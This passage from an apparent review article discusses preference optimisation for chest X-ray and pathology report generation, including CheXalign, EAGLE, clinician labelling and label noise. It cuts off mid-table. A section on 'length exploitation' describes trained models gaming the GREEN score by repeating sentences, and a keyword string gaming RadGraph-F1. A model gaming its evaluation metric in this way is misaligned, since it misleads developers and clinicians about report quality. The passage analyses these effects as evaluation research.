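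The sub-preferred report is an imperfect text to protect because it can still contain errors and omissions. Deleting sentences can remove an invented finding but can't add a missed one, so the report in the example still doesn't mention the enlarged heart. A sentence that puts the effusion on the wrong side also stays in, because its CheXbert label matches.

Liu and colleagues tested each component on 3,858 test samples from MIMIC-CXR, starting from EKAGen, an existing report generator. They calculated precision, recall and F1 from CheXbert labels.

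| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.456 | 0.367 | 0.380 | 0.201 |
| Plain DPO, random rejected report | 0.413 | 0.360 | 0.359 | 0.142 |
| DPO, similar rejected report | 0.445 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.186 |
| DPO, similar report with conflicting findings | 0.441 | 0.459 | 0.420 | 0.196 |
| The same, with the DPO-positive term | 0.455 | 0.467 | 0.427 | 0.200 |
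| Full method | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.443 | 0.207 |

Most of the advantage over plain DPO comes from the choice of rejected report. A random one differs from the true report in so many ways that the model can tell them apart without attending to the findings. The gain over the starting model is almost entirely in recall, so the full method mainly made the model mention more of the findings in the reference and did little to reduce invented ones. CheXbert also chose the pairs, so its F1 favours the method, and the RadGraph score changed by only 0.006. The benefit also varied with the starting model, with F1 rising from 0.276 to 0.360 for an older generator but only from 0.476 to 0.483 for the strongest. The study had no matched SFT control, and no clinicians read the generated reports.

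### Later tests of these pairs

Random rejected reports are not always harmful. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) used them on three families of models and found better RadCliQ scores on MIMIC-CXR and a second large dataset, with mixed results on a third. A radiologist compared 100 pairs of reports from one of the models and preferred the DPO version in 33 cases and the original in 7, with 60 ties. This is encouraging, but there was only one reader, and the paper doesn't mention blinding. It also has no SFT control, so the gain could come from further training on the true reports.

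Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, question treating the radiologist's report as the truth. They compared routine reports with radiologists' separate annotations of the same X-rays. The reports left out an enlarged heart in 14 of 32 cases and a pleural effusion in 16 of 142. Radiologists in intensive care, for instance, may be checking the position of a tube and not mention a mildly enlarged heart. A preference pair built from such a report can penalize the model for a true statement. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore treat an unmentioned finding as unknown and correct the DPO loss with an estimate of how common the finding really is. The correction improved detection in their tests, but it assumes that omissions within each type of finding don't depend on how the image looks. That is doubtful if radiologists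 tend to omit subtle cases.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*. They argue that reports by different writers differ in wording as well as in findings, and that DPO learns both differences. They have GPT-4o rewrite the model's own report to state the radiologist's findings while keeping the model's phrasing. On MIMIC-CXR, their method raised the CheXbert macro-average F1 from 0.389 to 0.437, compared with 0.415 for the method of Liu and colleagues with the same starting model. The rewriting has to be accurate, though. When GPT-4o worked without a list of the specific errors to fix, training on the resulting pairs left a second model slightly worse than before.

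Hu and colleagues also make the preference depend on the image. For each pair, they find a second, similar-looking X-ray that the rejected report describes correctly, and they reverse the preference for that image. Suppose training shifts the model towards one report by a margin $m$ regardless of the image. The two losses then add up to $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$, which is lowest at $m = 0$, where training began. So the model can lower the loss only by responding differently to the two X-rays. With the same rewritten pairs, adding this reversal raised F1 from 0.420 to 0.437 and RadGraph from 0.278 to 0.297. These are automatic scores, and no clinician compared the reports.

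## Preference pairs made from existing radiologist reports (CheXalign)

Liu and colleagues use the radiologist's report as the preferred answer in each pair. In CheXalign, Hein and colleagues instead pair reports that the model wrote, and use the radiologist's report only to grade them. They grade automatically because having radiologists compare outputs at scale is too expensive, and MIMIC-CXR already has a radiologist's report for each examination.

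CheXalign exists in two versions with different experiments. For the earlier version, *Preference Fine-Tuning for Factuality in Chest X-Ray Interpretation Models Without Human Feedback*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) graded the reports only with GREEN and asked four radiologists to compare the results. The final version, published in 2025 at the computational linguistics conference ACL, adds BERTScore as a second grader, a GREEN score corrected for length and a stronger starting model, CheXagent-2, but it has no comparable reader study.

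### From four samples to one pair

CheXagent writes four reports for each X-ray, and an automatic metric, called the "judge", is used to score each one against the radiologist's report. The highest-scoring report becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If the GREEN scores are 0.67, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, the first and last reports form the pair and the other two are not used. Hein and colleagues drop an X-ray when all four scores are equal, which happened for 1,246 of 80,000 examples in the 2024 version.

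A radiologist spending a minute on each of the remaining 78,754 pairs would need about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. GREEN takes about one second per report on a single graphics processor, according to Ostmeier and colleagues, so it could grade all 320,000 sampled reports in about four days. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) extends the recipe to CT reports, again with GREEN as the judge.

Because the model wrote both reports, they share its style. DPO is therefore less likely to learn differences in wording between the model and radiologists, the problem Hu and colleagues raised. However, even the preferred report can be poor. Preferred reports had a median GREEN score of 0.60, which is the score of a report with three matched findings and two clinically significant errors. The median for rejected reports was 0.22. As with GRPO, training can't teach the model to mention a finding that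 all the samples miss.

The ranking reflects a radiologist's judgement only of what the scan showed. The radiologist never compared two drafts or decided which mistake was worse. GREEN gives every clinically significant error the same weight. A report with four matched findings that misses a collapsed lung scores 0.8, and so does one with four matched findings that seriously understates the size of an effusion, though few radiologists would consider the two equally good. The omissions that Kobayashi and colleagues found in routine reports also distort the ranking. Clinicians can avoid both problems by labelling pairs directly, but Hein and colleagues set out to avoid that expense.

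### Five losses for the same pairs

The final version compares five ways of training on these pairs. The log-ratios in the table are between policy and reference model, as before.

| Loss | What it does |
|---|---|
| DPO | Widens the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected reports |
| Length-controlled DPO | Adds the difference in length to the DPO margin, so a pair teaches the policy less when the preferred report is the longer one |
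| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | Moves the gap towards a fixed target and penalises overshooting it |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) | Treats each report separately as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs |
| ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) | Adds a penalty on the rejected report to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred one, with no reference model |

DPO's loss on a single pair keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. IPO addresses this weakness by using the squared distance between the gap and $1/(2\tau)$ as its loss. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5, and training stops widening the gap once it reaches that value. KTO needs only a yes or no on each report, which a hospital could collect more easily than comparisons. But KTO was the slowest method, taking 2.2 times as long to train as DPO in the 2024 version, while ORPO took 0.7 times as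 long.

### Longer reports that missed just as much

When Hein and colleagues used GREEN both as the judge and to choose the training settings, DPO lengthened CheXagent's reports from an average of 55.8 words to 140.2. Most of the added text was repetition. The 2024 version found the same 2.5-fold increase. The lengths of its DPO reports fell into two clusters, and almost every report in the longer cluster repeated whole sentences. One DPO report received a perfect GREEN score of 1 even though it repeatedly stated that there was no pleural effusion, until it reached the length limit in mid-sentence.

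By GREEN's count, DPO reduced invented findings in the 2024 version from 1.82 to 1.16 per report. Missed findings barely changed, from 2.40 to 2.43, although the reports were two and a half times as long. Banerjee and colleagues had used DPO to remove comparisons absent from the reference report, but here these rose from 0.071 to 0.123 per report, even though the model received the earlier X-ray when one existed.

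A model can raise its GREEN score by repeating itself if the judge counts every statement each time it appears. A report with four matched findings, one invented finding and one missed finding scores $4/(4+1+1) \approx 0.67$. Printing the report twice doubles the matches and the invented finding, but the missed finding still counts once because it isn't in the text, so the score rises to $8/(8+2+1) \approx 0.73$. If the model repeats only its correct statements, the score is $8/(8+1+1) = 0.80$. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites CheXalign as an example of how a model can game a report score once that score becomes a training reward.

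The model learned to write longer reports because the preferred reports in the pairs were slightly longer. In the 2024 version, they averaged 56.3 words and the rejected ones 52.7. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO amplified this kind of bias in text-only models. The DPO loss has no term for length, so if longer reports are preferred more often, the model can lower its loss partly by making long reports more probable. Training with other losses also lengthened the reports in the 2024 version, by 79 per cent with IPO, 23 per cent with KTO and 9 per cent with ORPO.

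This form of reward hacking is called length exploitation. Other report scores can be exploited in other ways. *REVA-PO* (2026) shows that a string of common medical keywords can get a higher RadGraph-F1 than a more useful and readable report.

### A GREEN score corrected for length

The final version introduces LC-GREEN, which lowers a report's GREEN score when the report is long relative to its reference. A simplified version would divide the score by the ratio of the generated report's length to the reference's, but only when the generated report is longer. If the radiologist's report has 56 words, a 56-word generated report with a GREEN score of 0.67 keeps that score. A 140-word report that reaches 0.80 by repeating its correct statements is 2.5 times as long as the reference, so its score falls to $0.80/2.5 = 0.32$. The correction therefore moves the repetitive report from first place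 to second.

Hein and colleagues used LC-GREEN to choose the training settings, and this alone cut the average DPO report from 140.2 to 68.7 words. On CheXpert Plus, a Stanford chest X-ray dataset that they used only for testing, the resulting DPO model raised GREEN by 30 per cent, from 0.248 to 0.322, but raised LC-GREEN by only about 10 per cent, from 0.202 to 0.222. Length-controlled DPO improved both scores by about 32 per cent.

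A length penalty has its own drawbacks. If a radiologist's report notes only that there is no pneumothorax, any complete report will look too long by comparison. The penalty can also miss repetition in a report of normal length. One report from CheXagent-2, trained with GREEN as the judge, included two statements that there was no pneumothorax and two that there was no pleural effusion, all within about 60 words.

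Another option is to count errors instead of taking a ratio, as Corbière and colleagues do in RadMatch. Doubling the report in the example then raises the count from two errors to three, so repetition no longer helps. But a model can get a fairly low error count while reporting very little. Corbière and colleagues found that a fixed template describing every patient as normal had 2.53 clinically significant errors per MIMIC-CXR report, while CheXagent-2, the best of the ten chest X-ray models they tested, had 2.08. A model trained to minimise such a count could make most of its improvement by calling everything normal.

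### Large gains for CheXagent, small ones for CheXagent-2

Hein and colleagues checked for improvement with CheXbert, which they had not used to select the preference pairs. They averaged four F1 scores (micro and macro averages over 14 findings and over the five most common) and multiplied the result by 100. Before preference training, CheXagent scored 47.9 on MIMIC-CXR.

| Training of CheXagent | GREEN as judge | BERTScore as judge |
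|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Length-controlled DPO | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |

The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of loss. With BERTScore as the judge, all five losses scored within 1.6 points of each other, and each beat every result with GREEN. Length-controlled DPO with GREEN had one of the largest gains in LC-GREEN on CheXpert Plus, but its CheXbert score on MIMIC-CXR barely changed. One likely reason is that GREEN counts a correct "no pleural effusion" as a match, while CheXbert F1 mostly measures whether the report names the abnormalities that are present.

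CheXagent-2 had an average score of 55.1 before preference training, higher than the older model reached even with it. After DPO, the average was 56.4 with GREEN as the judge and 55.0 with BERTScore, but the 90 per cent intervals of all three averages overlap. Of the four component scores, only the micro-average over 14 findings rose clearly, from 57.8 to 59.7 with either judge. Hein and colleagues present the 56.4 as the state of the art at the time. The best competing model in their comparison, MAIRA-2, scored 52.3, so CheXagent-2 was already ahead before preference training.

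The averages don't show losses on individual findings. With BERTScore as the judge, CheXagent-2's F1 fell from 0.284 to 0.066 for pneumonia and from 0.235 to 0.127 for consolidation, but gains on common findings such as pleural effusion and an enlarged heart kept the average steady. With GREEN as the judge, F1 for pneumonia rose to 0.325, but F1 for fractures fell from 0.330 to 0.255.

### Why BERTScore was the better judge for CheXagent

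This result was unexpected. In the 2024 version, Hein and colleagues had considered BERTScore first but set it aside, because its language model was trained on general text and two similar sentences can have opposite clinical meanings. BERTScore also tracks radiologists' error counts less closely than GREEN does. The models trained on BERTScore's rankings do better when measured by CheXbert, but those trained on GREEN's rankings still score higher on GREEN. On CheXpert Plus, KTO reached a GREEN score of 0.341 with GREEN as the judge and 0.308 with BERTScore.

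Length may be part of the explanation. In one of the sets ranked with BERTScore, the preferred and rejected reports averaged 45.6 and 45.0 words, so training had almost no length bias to amplify. Ranking with BERTScore also separated the reports slightly better by their findings. For CheXagent, the CheXbert average was about 0.20 higher for the preferred reports than for the rejected ones with BERTScore, and 0.18 higher with GREEN. But the same two gaps appear for CheXagent-2, where BERTScore brought no gain, so the better separation can't be the full explanation.

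CheXalign's task is also easier than the one on which BERTScore does badly. A judge compares four reports that the same model generated for the same X-ray. These reports often differ in whether they mention a finding, which changes many words, and less often in a single word such as "left" or "right". BERTScore is reasonably good at ranking reports that differ in the first way.

Differences between the starting models may be a further reason. BERTScore measures how close a report is to the radiologist's wording, and CheXagent had a lot of room to improve on this. Its BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, was 0.041 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.136 for CheXagent-2. Preference training with BERTScore may have taught CheXagent what MIMIC-CXR reports usually mention and how they phrase it, which CheXagent-2 had already learned. If so, more SFT on the same reports might have produced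 much of the gain. Hein and colleagues compare their models only with the starting versions, without a matched SFT control, so the rise from 47.9 to 54.6 does not show that preferences were needed.

Later work gives some support for BERTScore as a training signal. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it as a GRPO reward and found that every report score improved, whereas using RadGraph-F1 as the reward improved only the RadGraph-F1 score and produced very short reports.

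### Testing for lost abilities

Training a model intensively on one task can make it worse at others, which is sometimes called the alignment tax. CheXagent can also identify the view from which an X-ray was taken, classify images, detect single or multiple diseases, answer questions and reason about whether a text fits an image. Hein and colleagues tested these six abilities after training the model on report pairs alone. In the 2024 version of the paper, the average score was 73.3 before training and between 72.6 and 73.3 afterwards, depending on the loss, with no statistically significant decline on any task. Average performance was also steady in the final version.

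The test rules out a large drop in performance, but it could miss a small one. On reasoning about image and text, the starting model scored 66.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 61.8 to 71.1, so the test would not detect a drop of two points. All six tasks also involve chest X-rays and were part of CheXagent's original training.

### What radiologists preferred

The reader study in the 2024 version covered 60 MIMIC-CXR test cases. For each case and each of five losses, a radiologist chose between a report from the starting model and one from the model trained with that loss. The losses included SimPO instead of the length-controlled DPO used later. SimPO averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens so that length brings no advantage.

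| Loss | GREEN on MIMIC-CXR (start: 0.249) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.354 | 0.17 |
| IPO | 0.349 | 0.23 |
| KTO | 0.340 | 0.55 |
| ORPO | 0.322 | 0.62 |
| SimPO | 0.315 | 0.48 |

The two methods with the highest GREEN scores did worst with radiologists. When readers rejected a DPO report, they most often said the other report was less repetitive. The most common reason for choosing an ORPO report was that it contained less false information, which is the improvement Hein and colleagues wanted. But the evidence for ORPO is thin, because 0.62, with a standard error of 0.06, is only about two standard errors above an even split. The standard errors also imply roughly 60 judgements per loss, or one reader per comparison, so we can't tell how often the four radiologists would have agreed.

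These win rates come from the 2024 version of the paper, and the final version's abstract doesn't mention them. ORPO's scores on CheXpert Plus are the same in both versions, so the ORPO model that radiologists liked best may well be in the final comparison too. But the radiologists didn't see reports from any model trained with BERTScore, including the KTO model that scored 54.6.

For the clinical reading in the final version, one radiologist colour-coded 18 reports on three selected cases. In two cases, the radiologist marked errors in the reports from models trained with BERTScore but none in those from models trained with GREEN, the reverse of the CheXbert ranking for CheXagent. Three selected cases aren't enough to determine which judge is better, and Hein and colleagues call for larger reader studies.

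## Preference data made with clinicians (EAGLE in pathology)

So far the preferences have come from existing reports and automatic scores. The obvious alternative is to ask clinicians directly. *EAGLE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training a VLM to answer questions about microscope images of tissue, does not do this, although its name begins with "expert-guided" and it includes "expert-verified" answers and an "expert panel". The panel consists of four image-analysis models, and no pathologist voted on any of the more than 150,000 preference pairs. The only human contribution to the pairs that the paper describes is a prompt written by a pathology expert.

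Ding and colleagues built the pairs automatically because pathology data are scarce and expert annotation is expensive. Labelling that many pairs by hand would take about 2,500 hours at a minute each.

### How EAGLE makes its pairs

EAGLE has three stages. The first is SFT, which joins a 7-billion-parameter language model to a pathology image encoder. The training data come from Quilt-LLaVA, an earlier pathology model whose developers took their data from narrated histopathology videos.

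In the second stage, the SFT model generates both answers in each pair. For the preferred answer, the expert's prompt describes the model as a specialist in pathological diagnosis and requests a high-quality answer. Ding and colleagues do not describe anyone checking the result.

How the rejected answer is made depends on whether the image shows a tumour. The four image-analysis models classify each patch by majority vote (Ding and colleagues don't say what happens in a two-two tie). If there is a tumour, Ding and colleagues use a map of the tumour patches to blank out part of the image, then prompt the SFT model for a relevant but low-quality answer. If there is none, a program looks for medical terms in the preferred answer and in the dataset's reference answer. It replaces each term the two share with one that appears only in the reference answer, and the SFT model smooths the wording.

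With this swap, DPO may teach the model to avoid a true finding. Suppose the reference answer mentions inflammation and fibrosis, and the preferred answer mentions only fibrosis. The rejected answer will then mention inflammation instead. The new sentence may be wrong in context, but the inserted term comes from the reference answer.

The third stage is standard DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. The trained model then replaces the SFT model, generates new pairs and is trained with DPO again, so the pairs reflect its current answers.

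### A large gain in recall and a small one elsewhere

Ding and colleagues measure recall, the percentage of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. PathVQA draws its questions from textbooks and digital libraries, and Quilt-VQA draws its questions from the videos. Quilt-Red and Quilt-NoRed contain the same questions, but only Quilt-Red marks the relevant area with a red ellipse.

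| Model | PathVQA | Quilt-VQA | Quilt-Red | Quilt-NoRed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilt-LLaVA | 13.2 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| EAGLE after SFT only | 13.5 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 42.9 |
| One round of DPO | 14.0 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 50.9 |
| Two rounds | 15.8 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| Three rounds | 15.8 | 66.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 53.1 |
| Four rounds | 13.2 | 65.2 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 51.0 |

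Two rounds raised the average by ten points over the SFT model. Some of this gain may come from further training, since there is no matched SFT control. Recall also favours long answers because it doesn't penalise extra words. Ding and colleagues note that the preferred answers in their pairs often contain more detail than the reference answers, which would teach the model to write longer answers. In one of their examples, about the absence of giant cells, EAGLE's answer is more than 200 words long, while Quilt-LLaVA's is about 90.

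The pathology models and the term swaps, the most pathology-specific part of the method, added little. When Ding and colleagues used random noise to produce the rejected answers instead, the average after one round fell only from 50.9 to 49.9, so about seven of the eight points gained in that round didn't depend on them.

When GPT-4 scored longer conversations about pathology images, EAGLE received 69.5 and Quilt-LLaVA 68.8. EAGLE was ahead in nine of 14 subspecialties and behind in five, including endocrine pathology, where it scored 66.3 and Quilt-LLaVA 79.9. The table in the main text shows only the nine subspecialties where EAGLE was ahead. Each subspecialty has just 21 to 25 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

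Five people also ranked the answers of five models on 84 cases. EAGLE came first in 193 of the 420 rankings and Quilt-LLaVA in 105. This is the best evidence that readers liked EAGLE's answers, but Ding and colleagues call the raters "users" without giving their profession, and they don't report whether the raters were blinded or how much they agreed with each other.

### The case and the person judging it

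In an earlier project, *Biomedical Visual Instruction Tuning with Clinician Preference Alignment* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2024), clinicians chose between two answers to a question about a biomedical image. The answers came from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Clinicians could pick one answer, both if they were equally good, or neither, which removed the question. Cui and colleagues used these choices as examples when GPT-4V wrote more training data, and to train a small model that selects the best of that data.

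The selection model learned from 400 GPT-4V ratings for every human choice, because human choices were so few. It agreed with clinicians on 61.6 per cent of test examples when the two counted equally, and on 66.7 per cent when each human choice counted 400 times as much as a GPT-4V rating. Agreement did not rise steadily with this weight, and a weight of 600 gave only 56.3 per cent. The final VLM was trained on the selected data with SFT, not DPO. GPT-4V scored its conversations at 68.6, compared with 64.2 for a version without the clinicians' input, but GPT-4V had also supplied most of the ratings used to train the selection model.

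Clinicians need to see enough of a case to judge an answer about it. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed evidence on this. Sixteen radiologists compared reports by Flamingo-CXR, a chest X-ray model, with the original reports. They saw one frontal X-ray, whereas the original radiologists had also had the patient's history and earlier scans. The raters marked references to those earlier scans as incorrect findings because they couldn't check them. Preference labels made this way would count true statements as errors. Raters should therefore see every image and note that the reports rely on, and be able to decline a case. Tanno and colleagues did first ask their raters whether the image was good enough to judge.

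Raters also need training suited to the question they are judging. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) describes two kinds of review for reports on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray technique common in dentistry. Radiologists ranked the reports and marked errors, while subspecialists from four clinical departments ranked and scored 25 reports per department from a clinical perspective. A radiologist is better placed to notice a fracture missing from a report, while the treating clinician knows better whether the report helps them decide what to do next.

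The clinicians' seniority also matters. The eight pathologists in *iSight* (2026), a study of stained tissue images, ranged from first-year residents to attending physicians. They labelled 200 images on their own before seeing the model's suggestion, and could then revise their answers. Recording the independent judgement first is also sensible for preference data, because otherwise the labels may partly reflect the model's suggestion.

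### Separating danger from poor style

A rater asked only which report is better may prefer a fluent report that omits a collapsed lung to a clumsy one that mentions it. Written criteria make this less likely. Tanno and colleagues told their raters to call an error clinically significant if it could harm the patient or influence a later decision, such as treatment.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, go further and give each abnormal finding a weight, using rules developed with chest radiologists:

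| Category | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with dangerous pressure in the chest | 1 |
| Needs action, but not urgently | Lung nodule | 0.5 |
| Worth recording, needs no action | Extra rib in the neck | 0.25 |
| Expected or benign | Age-related wear of the spine | 0 |

The category depends on the patient. Calcium in the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old but may need action in a 25-year-old, so a rater who doesn't know the patient's age can't apply the rules.

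CRIMSON is an automatic score that applies these weights. If nothing in a report is false, its score is the credit for correct findings divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. If the reference lists a tension pneumothorax and a nodule, a report that mentions only the pneumothorax scores $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$, and one that mentions only the nodule scores $0.5/1.5 \approx 0.33$. GREEN would give both 0.5, because each has one match and one significant error.

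Some of the weights are still debatable. If a moderate effusion is the only finding and a report places it on the wrong side, CRIMSON gives 0.5, whereas GREEN should give zero. Baharoon and colleagues reason that such a report still directs the radiologist's attention to the problem. That makes sense for a draft that a radiologist will check, but not for a report that someone might act on directly.

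Rating each quality separately also helps. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), six physicians compared generated and original reports on completeness, correctness, conciseness, readability and clinical utility, then gave an overall vote. The two radiologists in *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) also marked the passages that supported each choice. With labels like these, developers can build DPO pairs from correctness alone, or check whether the overall votes mostly follow readability.

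### Several raters and a rule for disagreement

Two radiologists judged each case in the Flamingo-CXR study, and they often disagreed. The raters considered the generated report at least as good as the original in 43 per cent of the US cases, while at least one of the two did in more than 60 per cent. The second figure is higher partly because it requires only one favourable vote. If each rater independently accepted 43 per cent of the reports, at least one of two would accept $1 - 0.57^2 \approx 68$ per cent. Whoever builds a dataset should therefore choose a rule for combining votes before anyone looks at the results.

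The best rule for combining clinicians' judgements depends on how the data will be used. Baharoon and colleagues also built RadJudge, a set of 30 test cases, and required three radiologists to agree on each ranking. This gives a clear standard for testing a metric, but a training set made the same way would leave out cases on which radiologists disagree. Kobayashi and colleagues counted a finding as potentially present if either of two radiologists thought it was definitely or probably present, which is a reasonable way to look for omissions. For a separate test set, they used the majority vote of five radiologists.

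Developers also need a rule for ties. Tanno and colleagues let their raters call two reports equivalent, since forcing a choice between them would mostly produce noise. Developers can drop ties from DPO or keep them with a target margin of zero. More generally, they can weight the loss for each preference direction by its share of the votes.

Three raters need three times as many hours as one, and more if each reads the full case. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025) describes traditional expert labelling as laborious and time-consuming. Cui and colleagues don't report how many clinicians took part or how many hours they spent, figures that would help hospitals plan.

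### Rare findings and more than one hospital

A random sample of cases contains few examples of rare findings. In the Indian hospital data that Tanno and colleagues used, fluid in the lungs (oedema) appeared in 0.19 per cent of training cases, so 10,000 random cases would include about 19. Flamingo-CXR matched expert labels on this finding less well than two radiologists did. For the reader study, Tanno and colleagues chose mostly abnormal cases (472 out of 554). Preference datasets also need to oversample specific rare findings, not just abnormal scans in general.

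In the same study, the generated reports for abnormal cases from MIMIC-CXR averaged 0.29 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.10 in the original reports. In the Indian data, the generated reports averaged 0.09, compared with 0.11 in the originals. The MIMIC-CXR reports were more detailed and less uniform, so a standard learned from one group of hospitals may not suit another.

Tanno and colleagues also collected edits, which are more informative than votes because they identify the faulty passage and supply a replacement. Each edit could become a DPO pair, although the team didn't train on them. Among the US reports that raters had edited, at least one radiologist rated the edited version at least as good as the original report in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent before editing. But some edits replaced a whole sentence with a single word, such as "Cardiomegaly", and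 a model trained on those could learn to write fragments.

Recent collections of clinician judgements meet some of these requirements, but they are small:

| Source | Clinicians | Judgements | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baharoon and colleagues (RadPref) | 3 chest radiologists | Ratings of two reports per case from 1 to 5, with errors and their severity | 100 cases |
| *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* | Subspecialists from 4 departments | Rankings and quality scores | 25 reports per department |
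| *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* | 2 radiologists | Choices on five qualities and overall, with supporting passages | 50 simulated cases |
| *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* | 6 physicians | Comparisons on five qualities and overall | 10 cases |
| *iSight* | 8 pathologists | Image labels, not preferences | 200 images |

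The researchers collected these judgements to test models and metrics. The largest set of preferences has 100 cases, far fewer than the thousands of pairs typically used in DPO for VLMs.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

Clinicians make mistakes when they are tired, hurried or unsure. Suppose 95 per cent of ideal raters would prefer report A to report B, and a slip reverses each recorded label with probability 0.2. The share of labels favouring A is then

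$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. The gap should be $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, but DPO learns $\log(0.77/0.23) \approx 1.21$. The model still prefers A, but less strongly than it should.

Label noise shrinks the gap most in the clearest cases. If 99.9 per cent of ideal raters would reject a report because it misses a collapsed lung, the true gap is 6.9, but the same noise reduces it to 1.38. A dangerous error then looks hardly worse than the flaw in the first example. These figures assume many labels on comparable pairs. With one label per pair, a model that memorises its training data will also learn the incorrect labels.

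If developers know the error rate, they can correct the average for it, since $(0.77 - 0.2)/(1 - 2 \times 0.2) = 0.95$. They could estimate the error rate by showing raters some pairs twice. A rater who has a stable opinion but slips independently at a rate of 0.2 would give the same label both times in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68$ per cent of cases.

Ding and colleagues argue that DPO is robust to such errors because each wrong pair affects only its own term in the loss and correct pairs outnumber wrong ones. This is reasonable for random errors. As evidence, they show that the model's rankings matched the labels for 53 per cent of pairs early in training and 89 per cent after 100 steps. But this shows only that the model learned the labels, and it would also learn systematically wrong ones. Over the same period, the implied reward fell to −6.7 for rejected answers and rose to only 0.03 for preferred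 answers. Almost the whole gap came from making rejected answers less probable, so it matters a lot whether those answers were wrong.

Errors don't average out when they all favour the same answer. The routine reports that Kobayashi and colleagues checked omitted an enlarged heart in 14 of 32 cases. If those reports supplied the votes on whether to mention it, DPO would learn a reward gap of $\log(18/14) \approx 0.25$ in favour of mentioning it, however obvious the finding. If more than half had omitted it, DPO would teach the model to omit it too.

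Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by deleting findings from 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the reports that mentioned them. A model trained with plain DPO reported fewer true findings as they deleted more. A DPO variant designed for noisy labels in general also missed many findings at the higher rates, but their correction for omissions kept sensitivity at 0.76 to 0.77. On real reports, the correction didn't help with enlarged hearts. The omitted cases looked different from the reported ones, which violates the correction's main assumption.

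### When clinicians want different things

Raters sometimes disagree because their preferences differ, not because anyone has made an error. If half the radiologists in a department want short reports and half want every normal structure listed, the labels will split evenly and DPO will learn a reward gap of zero. Random guessing would produce the same split. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by showing raters the same pair again, since someone with a firm preference will usually repeat the choice, but not by collecting more votes. The dataset therefore has to record who cast each vote.

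Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, train one report model that can serve different preferences. Its input includes a preference vector, a list of non-negative weights $p_1, \dots, p_m$ that add up to one. Each weight belongs to one automatic score $r_i$, and the reward for a report $y$ is

$$R(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\, r_i(y).$$

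Some of the scores measure word overlap with the reference report, and others measure agreement on disease labels. Suppose draft A scores 0.15 for overlap and 0.30 for disease labels, and draft B scores 0.10 and 0.45. If overlap has a weight of 0.8 and disease labels 0.2, A has the higher total, 0.18 to 0.17, but reversing the weights puts B ahead, 0.38 to 0.27.

A small network supplies the weights to the model by combining the preference vector with the image features. Its attention mechanism lets the vector influence which parts of the image count most. The model first learns to imitate reports. Xiao and colleagues then sample preference vectors at random and apply REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE makes a sampled report more probable if its weighted reward exceeds that of the report the model writes when it always picks the most probable next word. This second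 reward is the baseline, where GRPO would use the group's average reward. The method uses neither preference pairs nor DPO, despite its name. Users can change the weights without retraining the model.

The preference vectors are random, not supplied by clinicians, and the scores compare each report with a reference. Xiao and colleagues give the example of radiologists who value fluency over clinical accuracy, but word overlap measures similarity to one radiologist's wording, not fluency. A user who wants shorter reports has no weight to adjust. To represent real preferences, developers would need scores for the qualities that clinicians disagree about, and could then estimate each clinician's weights from their choices between reports. They would also have to keep some qualities out of the trade-off, because users can currently set the weight on disease findings to zero.

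## Nine DPO variants tested against supervised fine-tuning

CheXalign and EAGLE raised automatic scores, but neither team tested how much additional SFT alone would have improved the model. Kim and colleagues ran that test by training two 7-billion-parameter medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, with nine DPO variants and a matched SFT control. DPO did about as well as SFT on medical questions, but two reviewers found fewer severe errors in image captions after DPO.

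Kim and colleagues sampled 10,000 instructions with reference answers from each model's original training data. The SFT control learned to reproduce the reference answers. Most of the DPO variants used those answers as the preferred ones and added something to reject, so any lead over the control would have to come from the contrast between the two. Both SFT and DPO used three passes over the data, with separately tuned learning rates.

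### Contrasting answers, images or both

| What differs | Variant | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
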